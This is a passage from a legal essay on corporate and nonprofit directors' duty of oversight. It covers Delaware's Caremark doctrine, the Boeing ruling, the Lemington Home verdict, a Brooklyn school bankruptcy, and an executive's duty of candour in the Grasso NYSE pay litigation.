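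Stockholders also faced a procedural obstacle, because these claims belong to the corporation and its board normally decides whether to pursue them. To bypass the board, stockholders must plead specific facts showing that most directors cannot judge the matter impartially, for instance because they face a substantial likelihood of liability. Stockholders must do this before they can demand documents or testimony from the other side, so they rely largely on records they obtained by inspection.

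Zurn found several kinds of weakness in the alleged red flags:

- Many concerned business risk, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, defective parts from a supplier, and work done out of order on the assembly line.
- Some never reached the directors in a useful form. Two annual reports mentioned regulators' inquiries, but the stockholders did not show that the directors knew what those inquiries were about.
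- Some described problems that managers were already trying to fix.
- Others, such as debris left in aircraft and retaliation against inspectors, had no demonstrated connection with the missing bolts.

The closest call, at least to an outsider, was "stamping", where workers mark a manufacturing step as properly done when it wasn't. According to a 2023 report to directors, the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and two years of effort had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". A stricter judge might have asked when the board should stop waiting for management's plan to work. Zurn saw stamping as a known risk that managers were still working on, and counted it among the "yellow flags". Under the test Zurn applied, a red flag must create "a need to act so clear" that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.

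The stockholders also argued that the board had knowingly approved production targets that Boeing couldn't meet safely and legally. Zurn called this a half-hearted attempt at a *Massey* claim. The stockholders didn't allege that the targets themselves were illegal, and Boeing had repeatedly delayed them when problems arose.

Zurn worried that the stockholders' theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty, since a board that asked for more reports would also collect more alleged red flags. That concern is fair, but the ruling also means that a board can receive much discouraging information and still be quite safe, provided that managers are visibly doing something about it. Directors are protected if they have a reporting system and pay attention to it, even if it fails to catch the missing bolts.

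Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) presents it as a restatement of long-standing law, made while other states are telling companies that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* describes some narrowing of liability. Skadden's reading seems more accurate, because Zurn based the opinion almost entirely on earlier rulings.

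Other recent decisions have been mixed. In December 2023 the Delaware Supreme Court revived claims against the directors of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, over its part in the opioid crisis. In July 2025 the Court of Chancery rejected claims against the directors of Corcept Therapeutics because the stockholders had neither identified red flags that should have alerted the directors to an illegal scheme nor shown that they knew of one. That November, the National Law Review's *An Expansion of 'Caremark'* (2025) raised the possibility that another Chancery ruling had widened the duty. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) describes a period when Delaware judges seemed more receptive to such claims, including in the earlier Boeing case, before the door-plug ruling confirmed that the bar is high.

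Stockholders still have the best chance of winning a Caremark claim when a central safety risk is almost absent from the board's records, as at Blue Bell, or when the board knew about illegality and let it continue. The claim is much weaker against a board that received regular reports but failed to see what they meant.

### What would change for a charity

Few would dispute that a large charity's board needs some way to learn about serious trouble. More than twenty years before *Caremark*, Judge Gesell's ruling on Sibley Hospital faulted the trustees for failing to get information. The disagreement is over how badly a board must fail before a court will hold its members liable. Liability under *Caremark* requires bad faith, while liability for breaching the ordinary duty of care requires only carelessness, or in some states gross carelessness.

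This could have made a difference for Sibley's trustees. They had an annual audit and an Executive Committee, so they could have argued that the hospital had some oversight system, however poor. Most of them seem to have been complacent rather than dishonest, and a judge applying *Caremark* might well have found them not liable. The members of the Investment Committee would have been at more risk, since they knew for years that their committee never met. Gesell held the trustees to ordinary and reasonable care, so he did not need to decide what any of them privately understood about their duties.

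### The case for applying *Caremark*

The simplest argument for applying the duty to charities is that Delaware nonprofits normally fall under the same corporation statute, including section 141, on which Allen partly based the duty. His argument that a board cannot supervise without information applies equally to a hospital or a museum. The federal sentencing guidelines he cited also cover nonprofits.

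Delaware's judges have also applied corporate rules to charities. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's supreme court judged the directors of a charitable foundation by corporate standards rather than the stricter ones for trustees. Delaware's judges do hear suits brought in a charity's name. In *Gassis, et al. v. Corkery, et al* (2015), which reached the state's supreme court, a bishop sued partly on behalf of a Sudan relief fund.

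Allen thought a demanding test for liability was probably good for shareholders because it made qualified people more willing to serve as directors. The argument is at least as strong for charities, which often ask people to serve without pay. A retired accountant might reasonably refuse to join a food bank's board if missing one warning could mean losing their house.

Many Delaware charities may end up near the *Caremark* standard anyway. If a charity's certificate frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, a plaintiff seeking damages from them has to prove something worse. Without such a clause, it is less clear whether directors must pay for a grossly careless failure to monitor.

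### The case against

Allen's reasons for leniency depended heavily on shareholders. He wrote that shareholders who wanted better judgment from their directors should have elected different ones. He also argued that diversified investors benefit when directors take risks, because a gain at one company may offset a loss at another. Many charities have no outside voters, and a patient whose hospital runs out of money can't offset the loss as a diversified investor can.

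The statutes on care give opponents a stronger argument. California's section 5231 requires reasonable inquiry, which a director can fail to make without acting in bad faith. Cal State LA's *Duties and Liabilities of Trustees*, written for the university's own volunteers, says this standard applies whether or not they are paid. A California court that required proof of bad faith for every failure to monitor would effectively remove much of that requirement from the statute. Even so, volunteer-protection laws can limit what a careless director has to pay, so a standard that doesn't require bad faith may matter more for removal and corrective orders than for damages.

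The rule that stopped the Boeing plaintiffs protects a board's control of its own lawsuits from stockholders who try to take them over, so it fits poorly when a state attorney general brings the case. An attorney general also does not have to prove bad faith when enforcing a law that requires only ordinary care. *Boards of Directors on Notice with Recent Caremark Decisions*, an article for health-care professionals, quotes a lawyer named Strode who suggested that attorneys general might nevertheless act much as a shareholder would. Strode also expected judges to hold more directors liable after *Marchand*, but that looks less likely since the Boeing ruling.

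Mondaq's *New Judicial Evaluation of Caremark Standard* adds that federal investigators might not feel bound by *Caremark* when they assess a health system's compliance programme. A hospital board could satisfy Delaware's test and still have a programme that the Justice Department considers inadequate.

### What authority there is

According to a Mondaq comment from some years ago, no leading state or federal decision had conclusively applied the bad-faith test to a nonprofit board, and there still seems to be none. The better-known nonprofit cases rest instead on the duty of care. They include Gesell's decision and the verdict against the directors of the Lemington nursing home in Pennsylvania, where the jury did not have to find bad faith.

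A court might look for guidance in the *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, the American Law Institute's first restatement of charity law. The project began in 2000 as a set of principles and became a restatement in 2014 (The ALI Adviser, *Project Spotlight Restatement of the Law Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*). The institute's members approved the last part in May 2019 (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations Is Approved*, 2019), and it was published in 2021. Judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it (Nonprofit Law Blog, *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*).

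The Restatement's rule on loyalty, section 2.02, does not adopt or reject *Caremark*. It requires people who run a charity to act in good faith and in a way they reasonably believe to be in its best interests, in light of its purposes. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law* quotes an explanation that a good-faith belief about those interests must be "objectively reasonable". Opponents of *Caremark* could use this standard to support their case, because a sincere but unreasonable director could fail the Restatement's test and pass Delaware's. But the rule concerns what directors believe when they act and does not mention reporting systems or red flags. Section 2.03 covers care and the business judgment rule.

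In Delaware, a judge would probably start with *Caremark*, because the same statute and body of fiduciary law apply to charities and businesses. The outcome is less certain if the attorney general sues for something other than damages. The wording of section 5231 makes a bad-faith requirement much harder to defend for a charity incorporated in California, so the state of incorporation could decide the case.

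### Is a charity's mission "mission critical"?

Under *Marchand*, courts expect the most from boards where a risk is central to the corporation. The law firm Proskauer advises directors to find such risks by looking at the corporation's essential functions, particularly heavily regulated ones. A charity's most essential function seems to be pursuing its purpose. Aprill and Horwitz (2025) argue in *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits* that directors must serve the charity only in ways that advance its legal purposes. One might conclude that a charity's board must monitor its mission as closely as Blue Bell's board should have monitored listeria.

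Consider a charity that runs summer camps for children with diabetes. Three things might go wrong:

1. Staff ignore the legal rules for storing and giving insulin.
2. The camps are dull, and fewer children come each year.
3. The chief executive spends money given for the camps on a conference hotel.

The insulin problem is the closest to Blue Bell because it involves safety rules, it could kill someone, and the charity would probably not survive a serious failure. A board that had never arranged to hear about medical incidents would face a serious risk of liability under *Marchand*. The dull camps are a failure of the mission, but they are also an ordinary business risk. Directors should want to know about them, but a judge is no better placed to assess a camp's activities than a company's product line. Poor performance does not become a breach of the duty to monitor just because the mission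 is called "mission critical."

Charities differ most from businesses in how freely they can change what they do. A business can usually give up ice cream and build hotels if its board thinks that will be profitable. A charity is bound by its purposes and the terms of its gifts, so spending money meant for a camp on a hotel may be unlawful even if the hotel makes a profit. In *Oberly* the Delaware Supreme Court recognised something close to this when it wrote that those who control a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets.

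A charity's board should have a way to find out whether the charity is departing from its purpose, and having none would be risky under *Caremark*. How well the charity pursues that purpose remains largely a matter of judgment. The difficult cases are charities whose founding documents also specify how they must pursue it, for example by requiring them to run their camps "safely" or for the benefit of the public. A board that knowingly ignored such a condition could be ignoring a legal limit. But the vaguer the condition, the easier it is for directors to say they honestly thought the charity was meeting it, and an honest mistake is not enough for liability under *Caremark*.

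## Lemington Home: directors who ignored warnings

The Lemington Home for the Aged grew out of an effort in Pittsburgh in 1877 to help an elderly former slave who was living alone in a damp basement. It opened in 1883 and became the oldest independent nonprofit nursing home in the United States dedicated to African-American seniors. In its mission statement, the Home promised to care for residents whether or not they could pay. It closed in 2005, and eight years later a jury ordered more than a dozen of its former directors to pay damages.

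### A nursing home in trouble

In 1983 the Home moved into a new building with about 180 beds. The plan assumed a fairly even mix of patients on Medicare, on Medicaid and paying privately, but about 95% were on Medicaid, and the Home lost $429,000 in its first year there. The city, the county and several foundations kept it open. It was insolvent by 1999, according to *In re Lemington Home for the Aged* (2011), the first of two main opinions in the case from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania.

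Melody Causey became administrator and chief executive in 1997, and James Shealey became chief financial officer in 2002. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *In re Lemington Home for the Aged* (2015), state inspectors cited the Home for deficiencies at almost three times the average rate for Pennsylvania nursing homes. Many citations were for staff not recording the care they gave, which also made it hard to bill Medicare for it.

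Two residents died in suspicious circumstances in 2004. In July, staff found Terry Norwood, who had advanced diabetes, without a pulse. He had left instructions to be resuscitated, but nobody tried, and a nurse left a message on a doctor's pager. The state cited the Home for neglect, made its licence provisional and gave it 90 days to correct its deficiencies. Elaine Carrington died that December. State investigators found that staff did not know who was in charge during Causey's frequent absences, and concluded that she was not qualified for her job.

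Shealey kept no general ledger, the basic record of an organisation's accounts. In May 2005 William Terrence Brown, a consultant for a major creditor, repeatedly asked him for financial statements. Shealey locked himself in his office, and Brown waited outside until he came out. Shealey then admitted that nobody had kept any books since June 2004, and said he tracked the bank balance on a spreadsheet. The Home had also not billed Medicare since August 2004, which Brown estimated had cost it at least $500,000. Board minutes show that Shealey told the directors Brown had "received everything he requested".

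### What the directors knew, and what they did

The board was poorly placed to catch any of this. Its minutes were incomplete or missing, and often fewer than half the directors came to meetings. The bylaws called for a treasurer to chair a finance committee, but the home had no treasurer from November 2003 to January 2005. Even so, the directors had plenty of warnings.

| Date | Warning | What the board did |
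|---|---|---|
| 2001 | An independent study urged the board to replace Causey with a "seasoned nursing home administrator". | It obtained a $178,000 grant to search for one, but kept Causey. |
| 2002 and 2003 | The annual audits warned that the Home might not survive. | It left the treasurer's post empty from November 2003. |
| March 2004 | The board learned that the Home had deducted insurance premiums from employees' pay but not paid the insurer. | Neither opinion mentions a response. |
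| April or May 2004 | Causey, by her account, told the board that her doctors had put her on part-time work. State law required a full-time administrator. | It kept her on at full salary. |
| May 2004 | Causey recommended bankruptcy. | It considered other options, including a $1 million loan, but declined to commission the viability study that the lender required. |
| July 2004 | Norwood died, and the state made the Home's licence provisional. | It kept Causey in charge. |
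| December 2004 | The board knew that Shealey was not keeping financial records. | It gave him a role that its chairman described as a "CEO type figure". |
| January 2005 | The board discussed Causey's absences, weeks after Carrington's death. | It voted to dismiss Causey, stop admissions and close the Home. |

The two sides disagreed at trial about when the directors learned that Causey was working part-time, and neither court opinion gives the date they heard about each death. But the directors did know that the Home's deficiency rate was three times the average.

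The most telling fact is that the Pittsburgh Foundation, which had paid for the study, then gave the board a grant to act on it, so the directors could not claim they lacked the money. According to the Third Circuit, Causey decided to use the grant for other purposes, which means the board let her control the money meant for replacing her.

The directors did take legal advice, meet several times to discuss the crisis, and pursue a merger with the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The Home filed for bankruptcy in April 2005. In June, when nobody offered to fund or buy it, the bankruptcy judge approved its closure.

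### Careless without being disloyal

The Home's creditors sued the directors and officers on behalf of the bankrupt corporation. In 2010 a trial judge dismissed the case without a trial, relying largely on the business judgment rule and on the board's meetings and legal advice. The Third Circuit reversed in 2011. It explained that the rule applies only if directors used reasonable diligence, and that there was evidence of "numerous red flags" about both officers and of the board's refusal to commission the viability study.

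The trial judge had also borrowed Delaware's rule that a challenger must show gross negligence. Pennsylvania is stricter. Its courts can hold directors liable for ordinary negligence that causes the corporation a loss, even if they committed no fraud and gained nothing personally. The state's nonprofit statute, like California's, requires ordinary care and reasonable inquiry.

At the 2013 trial, the judge threw out the claim that the directors had been disloyal but let the jury decide whether they had been careless. The jury found that they had, and the Third Circuit upheld the verdict in 2015. The directors were at fault for failing to remove Causey and Shealey once the results of their mismanagement became apparent. They could not use the reliance defence because they had, in the court's words, "stuck their heads in the sand" despite having several independent reports on Causey's shortcomings.

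An appeals court reviewing a jury's verdict reads the evidence in the winner's favour, so the opinion establishes only that a reasonable jury could find these directors careless. The jury also did not have to find bad faith, which a *Caremark* claim requires.

Pennsylvania lets a nonprofit adopt a bylaw that limits its directors' personal liability to self-dealing, wilful misconduct and recklessness, and the Home had one. The Third Circuit acknowledged this in an amending order, *In re Lemington Home for Aged* (2011), but said a trial was still necessary because the directors might have engaged in self-dealing. The trial produced no evidence that they had, yet the court's 2015 opinion upheld the verdict against them without mentioning the bylaw. Years of ignoring warnings might well amount to recklessness, but the court did not say so. *Lemington* is therefore weaker authority than it first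 appears against directors whose charity has such a bylaw. Such a bylaw cannot give officers the same protection.

### Who had to pay

The jury made three kinds of award:

- **Compensation:** $2.25 million against fifteen of the seventeen defendants jointly, so that any one of them could have to pay the whole sum. The court upheld it.
- **Punitive damages against the officers:** $1 million against Shealey and $750,000 against Causey. The court upheld both.
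- **Punitive damages against five directors:** $350,000 each. The court struck these out.

Punitive damages are meant to punish outrageous conduct, so they depend on the defendant's state of mind. The trial judge had defended the $350,000 award against each of the five directors by saying that they received more correspondence about the closure than their colleagues did. The Third Circuit accepted that a director's knowledge is relevant to whether the director is liable for failing to act, but held that receiving correspondence does not prove malice or a "wholly wanton disregard" of other people's rights. None of the five had profited, and witnesses had barely mentioned three of them.

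Unlike the directors, the officers faced evidence that they had served themselves. Causey had collected a full salary for part-time work. She first testified that she had worked at least 35 hours a week. After the creditors' lawyer reminded her that she had reported 20 to 24 hours on a benefits application, she conceded that she was part-time. Shealey had proposed that a local church buy the Home and make him president and chief executive of the new business.

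The jury also found the defendants liable for "deepening insolvency", which means fraudulently increasing an insolvent corporation's debts and prolonging its life. The board had decided in January to close the Home but hid this from creditors for more than three months, while the number of residents and the Home's income fell. During the bankruptcy it also failed to report a payment of nearly $1.4 million that might have helped attract a buyer. Other courts have refused to recognise this kind of claim, and the Third Circuit left open whether it applies to nonprofits in the same way, because the defendants had not raised the point.

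*Court of Appeals to Directors of Nonprofits*, a note on the case by the law firm Pillsbury, calls the decision unusual but treats it as a warning that directors can be liable even if they were not disloyal.

### Why the creditors could sue

A claim against a charity's directors for losing its money normally belongs to the corporation, as it would in a business, and boards rarely sue their own members. Donors usually can't sue because they have already given the money away. Residents can sue over personal injuries but usually not over the charity's losses, although Sibley Hospital's patients brought a case about its finances.

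When the Home went bankrupt, its board lost control of the Home's right to sue its directors. That right became part of the bankruptcy estate, the pool of assets from which creditors are paid, and in November 2005 the judge allowed a committee of unsecured creditors to sue on the estate's behalf. The Third Circuit added that directors of an insolvent corporation owe their duties to its creditors as well as to the corporation. The D&O Diary's *An Alarming Liability Award Against Not for Profit Organizations Directors and Officers* (2015) cites the case as a reminder that claimants other than shareholders can sue nonprofit directors.

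Directors can argue against such a suit that if the charity did wrong through its board and managers, the people suing in its name should be in no better position than the charity. The trial judge in *Lemington* accepted this argument. The Third Circuit did not, because there was evidence that the insiders had acted for themselves and against the Home's interests. If they had, it would be unfair to treat their wrongdoing as the Home's own.

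### A school that ran out of money

The same objection failed in New York nine years after the second *Lemington* opinion. The Science, Language, and Arts International School was a nonprofit elementary school in Brooklyn that taught in French and Mandarin. Jennifer Wilkin founded it in 2013 and was both its executive director and, for most purposes, the chair of the board that was supposed to supervise her. The school went bankrupt in January 2022. The bankruptcy trustee, who collects a bankrupt organisation's assets for its creditors, sued Wilkin and five other directors for $27 million.

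According to the trustee, the school failed to pay payroll taxes, lost its tax exemption for years for not filing returns, and never had annual audits. It took on a lease far beyond its means, and the landlord sued for about $24.6 million. Wilkin allegedly borrowed $200,000 from the school, interest-free, to buy a summer camp in her own name, and signed the school's consent as both executive director and board chair. In July 2021 she told parents that rumours of closure were false. The school collected almost $900,000 in tuition for the coming year, then announced 13 days before term began that it would not open.

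Judge Elizabeth Stong of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of New York refused to dismiss any of the claims. She ruled on Wilkin and the five other directors in separate 2024 decisions, both named *In re Science, Language, and Arts International School*. Wilkin argued that she had merely trusted the professionals hired to manage the school's finances. The other directors argued mainly that they had tried in good faith to save an insolvent school, and that the business judgment rule protected them even if they had failed.

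Stong replied that the trustee had plausibly alleged conflicts of interest, carelessness and a lack of good faith, which would remove the directors' protection. Much of the material came from the directors' sworn testimony. One said the board should have "pressed for more accurate and regular, and professional financial records". Another, who had chaired the board for six months, had not realised that Wilkin chaired it at other times, or that the board could remove her. A third acknowledged that the school had no treasurer while she was a director.

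Under the ruling, the trustee could sue the directors for harming the school, but not for refunds on the parents' behalf. The parents had brought their own class action for those refunds.

The trustee cited *Lemington* as a case of gross negligence, although the Third Circuit had applied a standard of ordinary care. Stong had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and she wrote that "questions of proof will be left for another day," so her decision carries less weight than a verdict.

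### Would the result be the same for a board kept in the dark?

Both organisations were insolvent, which mattered mainly for who could sue. The directors would have owed the same duty of care if the Home had been solvent. An attorney general could bring a similar claim against the board of a solvent charity, though it might be harder to show what losses the board's inattention had caused.

The warnings are a more serious limit on how far the case applies to other directors. They came from state inspectors, auditors and an independent study, and Causey herself told the board that she was working part-time and that the Home should file for bankruptcy. A director who hears this and does nothing is in a very different position from one whose chief executive reports good news and hides the rest.

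Some of the facts were hidden, though. Shealey misled the board about what he had given Brown, and one of the school's directors testified that she had not known about Wilkin's loan. In 2011 the creditors argued that Lemington's board did not know the state of its accounts because it had never filled the treasurer's post. A deceived board should worry most about this argument because, under it, directors are at fault for giving up their means of finding out. But when the Third Circuit upheld the verdict in 2015, it relied on what the directors knew and did not mention the empty post.

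The school case is closer to one of concealment. The trustee alleges that the directors either knew about the $200,000 loan or were so neglectful that they missed it. One director acknowledged that the board should have known, since her own law firm had represented Wilkin in buying the camp. Still, the directors had other reasons to look harder. One testified that the board had known since 2019 that the school could not pay its bills on time, and that Wilkin had told them she was overwhelmed. Directors of a solvent charity with a capable and secretive chief executive may have no such reason.

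## The New York Stock Exchange: what a chief executive must tell the board about his pay

Until 2006 the New York Stock Exchange was a nonprofit corporation, though not a charity. Its board included the heads of some of Wall Street's largest firms and could afford any adviser it wanted. Yet many directors testified that they had not known how much the exchange owed its chief executive.

Richard Grasso joined the exchange in 1968 and became its chairman and chief executive in 1995. On August 27, 2003, the exchange announced that it would pay him $139.5 million immediately. The announcement left out another $48 million that he was due later, for a total of $187.5 million. Three weeks later the board voted 13 to 7 to ask for his resignation, and he resigned. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued him in 2004 under the state's Not-for-Profit Corporation Law. The case produced several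 opinions, all named *People v Grasso*.

### A pension that grew with the bonuses

Grasso's salary stayed at about $1.4 million, but his yearly bonus reached $16.1 million for 2001. Under his 1999 contract he also received a deferred award worth half of each bonus, payable when he left, so an extra $1 million in bonus normally cost the exchange $1.5 million. Most of the bonus also counted towards his pension, which depended on his years of service and his highest average pay over three consecutive years.

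By 1999 he had built up about $36 million in pension benefits. By 2002 the figure was more than $110 million, roughly twice the exchange's pre-tax profit that year.

Each February a compensation committee recommended the executives' pay for the previous year, and the full board voted later the same day. Grasso left the room while the directors discussed his pay. They did not discuss the value of his pension at these meetings. In 1998 the committee's chairman, Bernard Marcus, had proposed telling the board the cost of executives' pensions every year, but directors' testimony indicates that his successor, Kenneth Langone, did not do so. Some committee members did not learn how large the pension was until the summer of 2002, when Grasso wanted to extend his contract and collect some of the money early.

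After Grasso left, the exchange hired a law firm to investigate. The firm reported that he had personally chosen the members of the compensation committee and had influenced who joined the board. It also concluded that his pay for 2000 and 2001 was three to four times what was reasonable. No court tested these conclusions at trial.

### The October 2006 ruling

In *People v Grasso*, the trial judge (Ramos, 2006) ruled without a trial that Grasso had breached his duty to the exchange by failing to disclose the size of his pension. Ramos wrote that an officer who deals with the corporation on his own behalf is "strictly obligated" to disclose all material facts. The pension was material because the $36 million owed in 1999 equalled 48% of the exchange's net income that year. Because Grasso had not disclosed the pension's size, the committee had set his pay year after year without knowing what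 he was really earning.

Grasso raised several defences, and Ramos rejected them all:

- **The committee already knew.** It had discussed the pension in 2001 and 2002, and outside lawyers had written three reports on it. Ramos thought any "inadvertent knowledge" was irrelevant, because Grasso should have disclosed the balance himself, and earlier.
- **Nobody could know the final amount.** The exchange set money aside for the pension every year, and its staff prepared estimates before each February review. They did not show these to the board.
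- **It would have been improper for him to brief the board on his own pay.** Ramos said this turned the law "on its head". Grasso and his staff prepared the committee's papers, so nobody else was likely to order the figures included.
- **He was out of the room and could not tell what the directors knew.** He had testified that he read the minutes of all board meetings, including those he missed. Ramos held that he had to make sure the board was fully informed.
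- **He did not know the amount himself until the fall of 2002.** Ramos found this "shocking".

Ramos rejected Grasso's last defence, a plea of ignorance, writing that a fiduciary who was unaware of a liability of more than $100 million, or even $36 million, had clearly violated the duty of care. His reasoning also covers the directors, because he had just noted that many of them said they didn't know either, and he went on to say that every board member must understand the organisation's business. He made no finding against any director, though people often read the passage as a ruling against them. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in *Trying to Curb My Enthusiam* (2006), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, presented it as harsh words for the board.

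The decision surprised specialists. One pay lawyer told the Journal he had never heard of a court finding a breach because someone failed to disclose "all the numbers" of a supplemental pension.

### What the board may have known

On July 1, 2008, the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court, reversed Ramos's decision. *People v Grasso* (McGuire 2008) held that he should not have decided the question without a trial, because someone weighing the evidence could reasonably conclude that the board did know. The board had authorised a payment of Grasso's accumulated pension in 1995. In 1999 it approved a contract that moved the balance into a savings account for him, and it later took steps to slow the pension's growth. In 2003 it approved the final package after vigorous discussion and with expert advice.

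There was also evidence that Grasso reasonably believed the directors were informed. If he did, he might have a reliance defence under section 717(b).

Mazzarelli, the one judge who partly dissented, agreed that the question needed a trial but put more of the blame on the directors. Their testimony suggested that many did not know the pension's exact value. But they were financially sophisticated, they had approved contracts that set out the formula, and none had independently examined what the pension would cost. Because they "arguably failed to educate themselves", she thought a judge could not declare without a trial that Grasso had breached his duty.

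Because it was reversed, Ramos's opinion has little force as precedent, and a lawyer who cites it has to disclose the reversal. But McGuire disagreed with Ramos about what the evidence established, and did not hold that a chief executive may stay silent about a large pension the board doesn't know about.

### The column missing from the worksheet

An April 2008 ruling about Langone by the same court shows in more detail how directors can receive a document and still miss what matters in it. The attorney general accused Langone of misleading the board about the deferred award. According to the Appellate Division, First Department's *People v Grasso* (2008), the committee's worksheets had a column giving the exact value of these awards while Marcus was chairman. After Langone took over in June 1999, the worksheets no longer had that column, and their totals left out the awards. A note beneath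 each table said that Grasso would receive 50% of his variable pay in the deferred plan, but it gave no amount.

| Pay for | Total in the table | Left out of the total | Actual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $8 million | $3.3 million deferred award | $11.3 million |
| 2000 | $15 million | $6.8 million deferred award and a $5 million special award | $26.8 million |
| 2001 | $12 million | $8.05 million deferred award and a $10.5 million special award, which a note did mention | $30.55 million |

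Two committee members testified that they thought Grasso had earned about $8 million for 1999. Another put his pay for 2000 at $15 million. Three directors believed they had approved pay in the $20 million range for 2001. But four directors said they understood before voting that Langone was recommending a $3.3 million deferred award for 1999.

A human resources official testified that her superior had told her to remove the column because Grasso did not want it shown. She thought the old version was clearer, but the change didn't trouble her. A note mentioned the award, she said, "so I felt that the information was there".

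The court voted three to two to send the claim against Langone to trial. The majority thought it unclear who had ordered the change and whether Langone had explained it. It also left for trial whether the confused directors should have asked questions.

McGuire's dissent makes a strong case for Langone. Only the committee received the worksheets, but the complaint accused him of misleading the full board. Several people who attended the board meetings testified that he had mentioned the award, and nobody testified that he had not. Minutes normally record what a board decides, so the award's absence from them proved little. It was also unsurprising that directors misremembered a total when lawyers asked about it years later.

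McGuire also thought that halving a bonus was too simple to confuse anyone, which is fair for 1999 and 2000 but less convincing for 2001. Half of the variable pay in the table for that year came to $5.3 million, but the actual award was $8.05 million, so a director who read the note and did the arithmetic correctly could still have been wrong by nearly $3 million. The difference seems to have arisen because part of the special award also counted as variable pay.

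### How the case ended

The case never went to trial. On June 25, 2008, New York's highest court dismissed four of the claims against Grasso. Kaye (2008), in *People v Grasso*, explained that those claims would have made him liable because his pay was too high, whereas the legislature required proof of an officer's fault.

The claims that depended on fault, including the one about disclosure, failed six days later for an unrelated reason. In March 2006 the exchange had become a for-profit company through a merger. McGuire held that the attorney general could no longer pursue Grasso or Langone, because any money recovered would go to a business whose owners could sue for themselves. Mazzarelli objected that state law lets pending lawsuits continue after such a merger. She warned that "con men and swindlers" could raid a nonprofit and then escape by merging it into a business. McGuire replied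 that a court could treat such a case differently.

The attorney general's office decided not to appeal, and its spokesman said the case was over "for all intents and purposes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grasso case 'over' after court dismisses pay claims* (2008). Grasso kept the $139.5 million. He had agreed in 2003 to give up the other $48 million, and the courts rejected his later claim for termination benefits. No court decided whether the directors had known about the pension or whether Langone had misled them.

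### Where the duty of candour comes from

Ramos derived Grasso's duty from the general duty of loyalty, since section 717 does not mention candour. Other sources describe the duty more exactly, such as section 8.11 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, which applies to officers because they are agents of their corporation. Officers must make a reasonable effort to give the corporation facts that they know, have reason to know or should know, if those facts are material to their work or they have reason to know that the corporation would want them. The duty does not cover facts that officers cannot reveal without breaching a superior duty to someone else.

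The Restatement also lets the person in charge decide what they want to be told. A board can therefore require its chief executive to report every new contract above a certain size, or ask not to be told about small ones. If the board has given no instructions, a court has to work out what the executive should have realised it would want to know.

Section 8.42 of the Model Nonprofit Corporation Act requires officers to tell the superior, board or committee they report to about matters within their functions that they know to be material to it. They must also report actual or probable serious violations of law and breaches of duty. This second requirement overlaps with the duty to report red flags that the Delaware court recognised in *McDonald's*.

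The wording of section 8.42 of the Model Act is more favorable to an uninformed officer than the Restatement's. If Grasso did not know what his pension was worth, he did not have the information that the Model Act would have required him to report. Under the Restatement, a judge could ask whether he should have known. Even under the Model Act, he could have been careless in not finding out.

Delaware's judges have developed their own version of this duty, mostly in cases about the sale of companies. They say directors have an "unremitting obligation" to be candid with one another (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Disclosure Regarding Director's Conflict During Merger Negotiations*, 2020).

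In *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020), investors sued over an $18 billion merger between the consulting firm Towers Watson and the insurance broker Willis. John Haley, the chairman and chief executive of Towers, led the negotiations. His board knew he was in line to run the combined company, but the investors alleged that he did not tell the board about a proposal to pay him much more in that job. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead, without finding that Haley had misled anyone.

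### What counts as material

The duty covers only material facts, because an executive can't tell the board everything and sending it every email wouldn't make it better informed. In *Haley* the court used a definition from *Brehm v. Eisner*, under which a fact is material if it is relevant and important enough to matter to directors when they make a decision with due care. There is little guidance beyond that. The law firm Morris James observes that courts have said less about what directors must tell one another than about what companies must tell stockholders.

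Size is one consideration, and Ramos relied heavily on it. A liability equal to nearly half of a year's net income would matter to almost any board. At a small charity, a promise of $50,000 might matter just as much.

Whether a fact is material also depends on the decision before the board. The pension would have been worth mentioning at any time, but it was especially important each February, because the bonus the directors were about to approve could increase it. Facts that show an executive's personal interest, whether in pay or in outside investments, deserve particular care because directors need them to judge how far to trust the person advising them.

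Judges disagree most about facts that add detail to something the board already knows. According to Sherry's (2020) summary of the ruling, the one dissenting judge in *Haley* thought the Towers directors already expected the chief executive's pay to rise, so the proposal added nothing important. The majority's view seems better, because a director might let a chief executive who expects a normal raise negotiate a merger, but hesitate if the executive has been discussing a far larger one.

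Grasso's savings plan raised a similar problem. It allowed executives to withdraw money before they left only in cases of hardship. A pay consultant wrote in his notes in January 2003 that the exchange would need to amend the plan, but the minutes do not show that anyone told the directors. McGuire thought this made no legal difference, since the board could change its own plan and had knowingly approved the payment. Mazzarelli thought it might matter whether the directors realised they were making an exception. A careful director would probably have wanted to know, at least to ask why Grasso needed an exception.

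### Available or disclosed?

A board can find out almost everything about a chief executive's pay if it looks. Directors have a right to inspect the records, and they usually approve the contract. If the board's ability to find the information counted as disclosure, the chief executive's duty of candour would require very little.

Ramos came close to saying that Grasso had to tell the directors about his pay himself, whatever they had learned elsewhere. That goes too far as a basis for liability. In the Langone case, the attorney general had to prove that the breach was a substantial factor in causing a loss. If directors already know the true figure and approve it, the executive's silence has probably not caused the organisation a loss.

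The cases are harder when the directors had the information about his pay but may never have put it together. A reasonable test seems to be what a director would have understood after reading the meeting papers with ordinary care. By that test, the note on the worksheet for 1999 was a poor form of disclosure, since a reader had to halve one number and add it to another, but could do so.

Grasso's contract contained the pension formula, but a director would have needed Grasso's pay history and years of service, and some actuarial help, to calculate the pension. The staff had already prepared estimates and kept them out of the directors' papers. The board's approval of the contract in 1999 is also weak evidence of what directors had in mind in 2002, especially any who had joined since.

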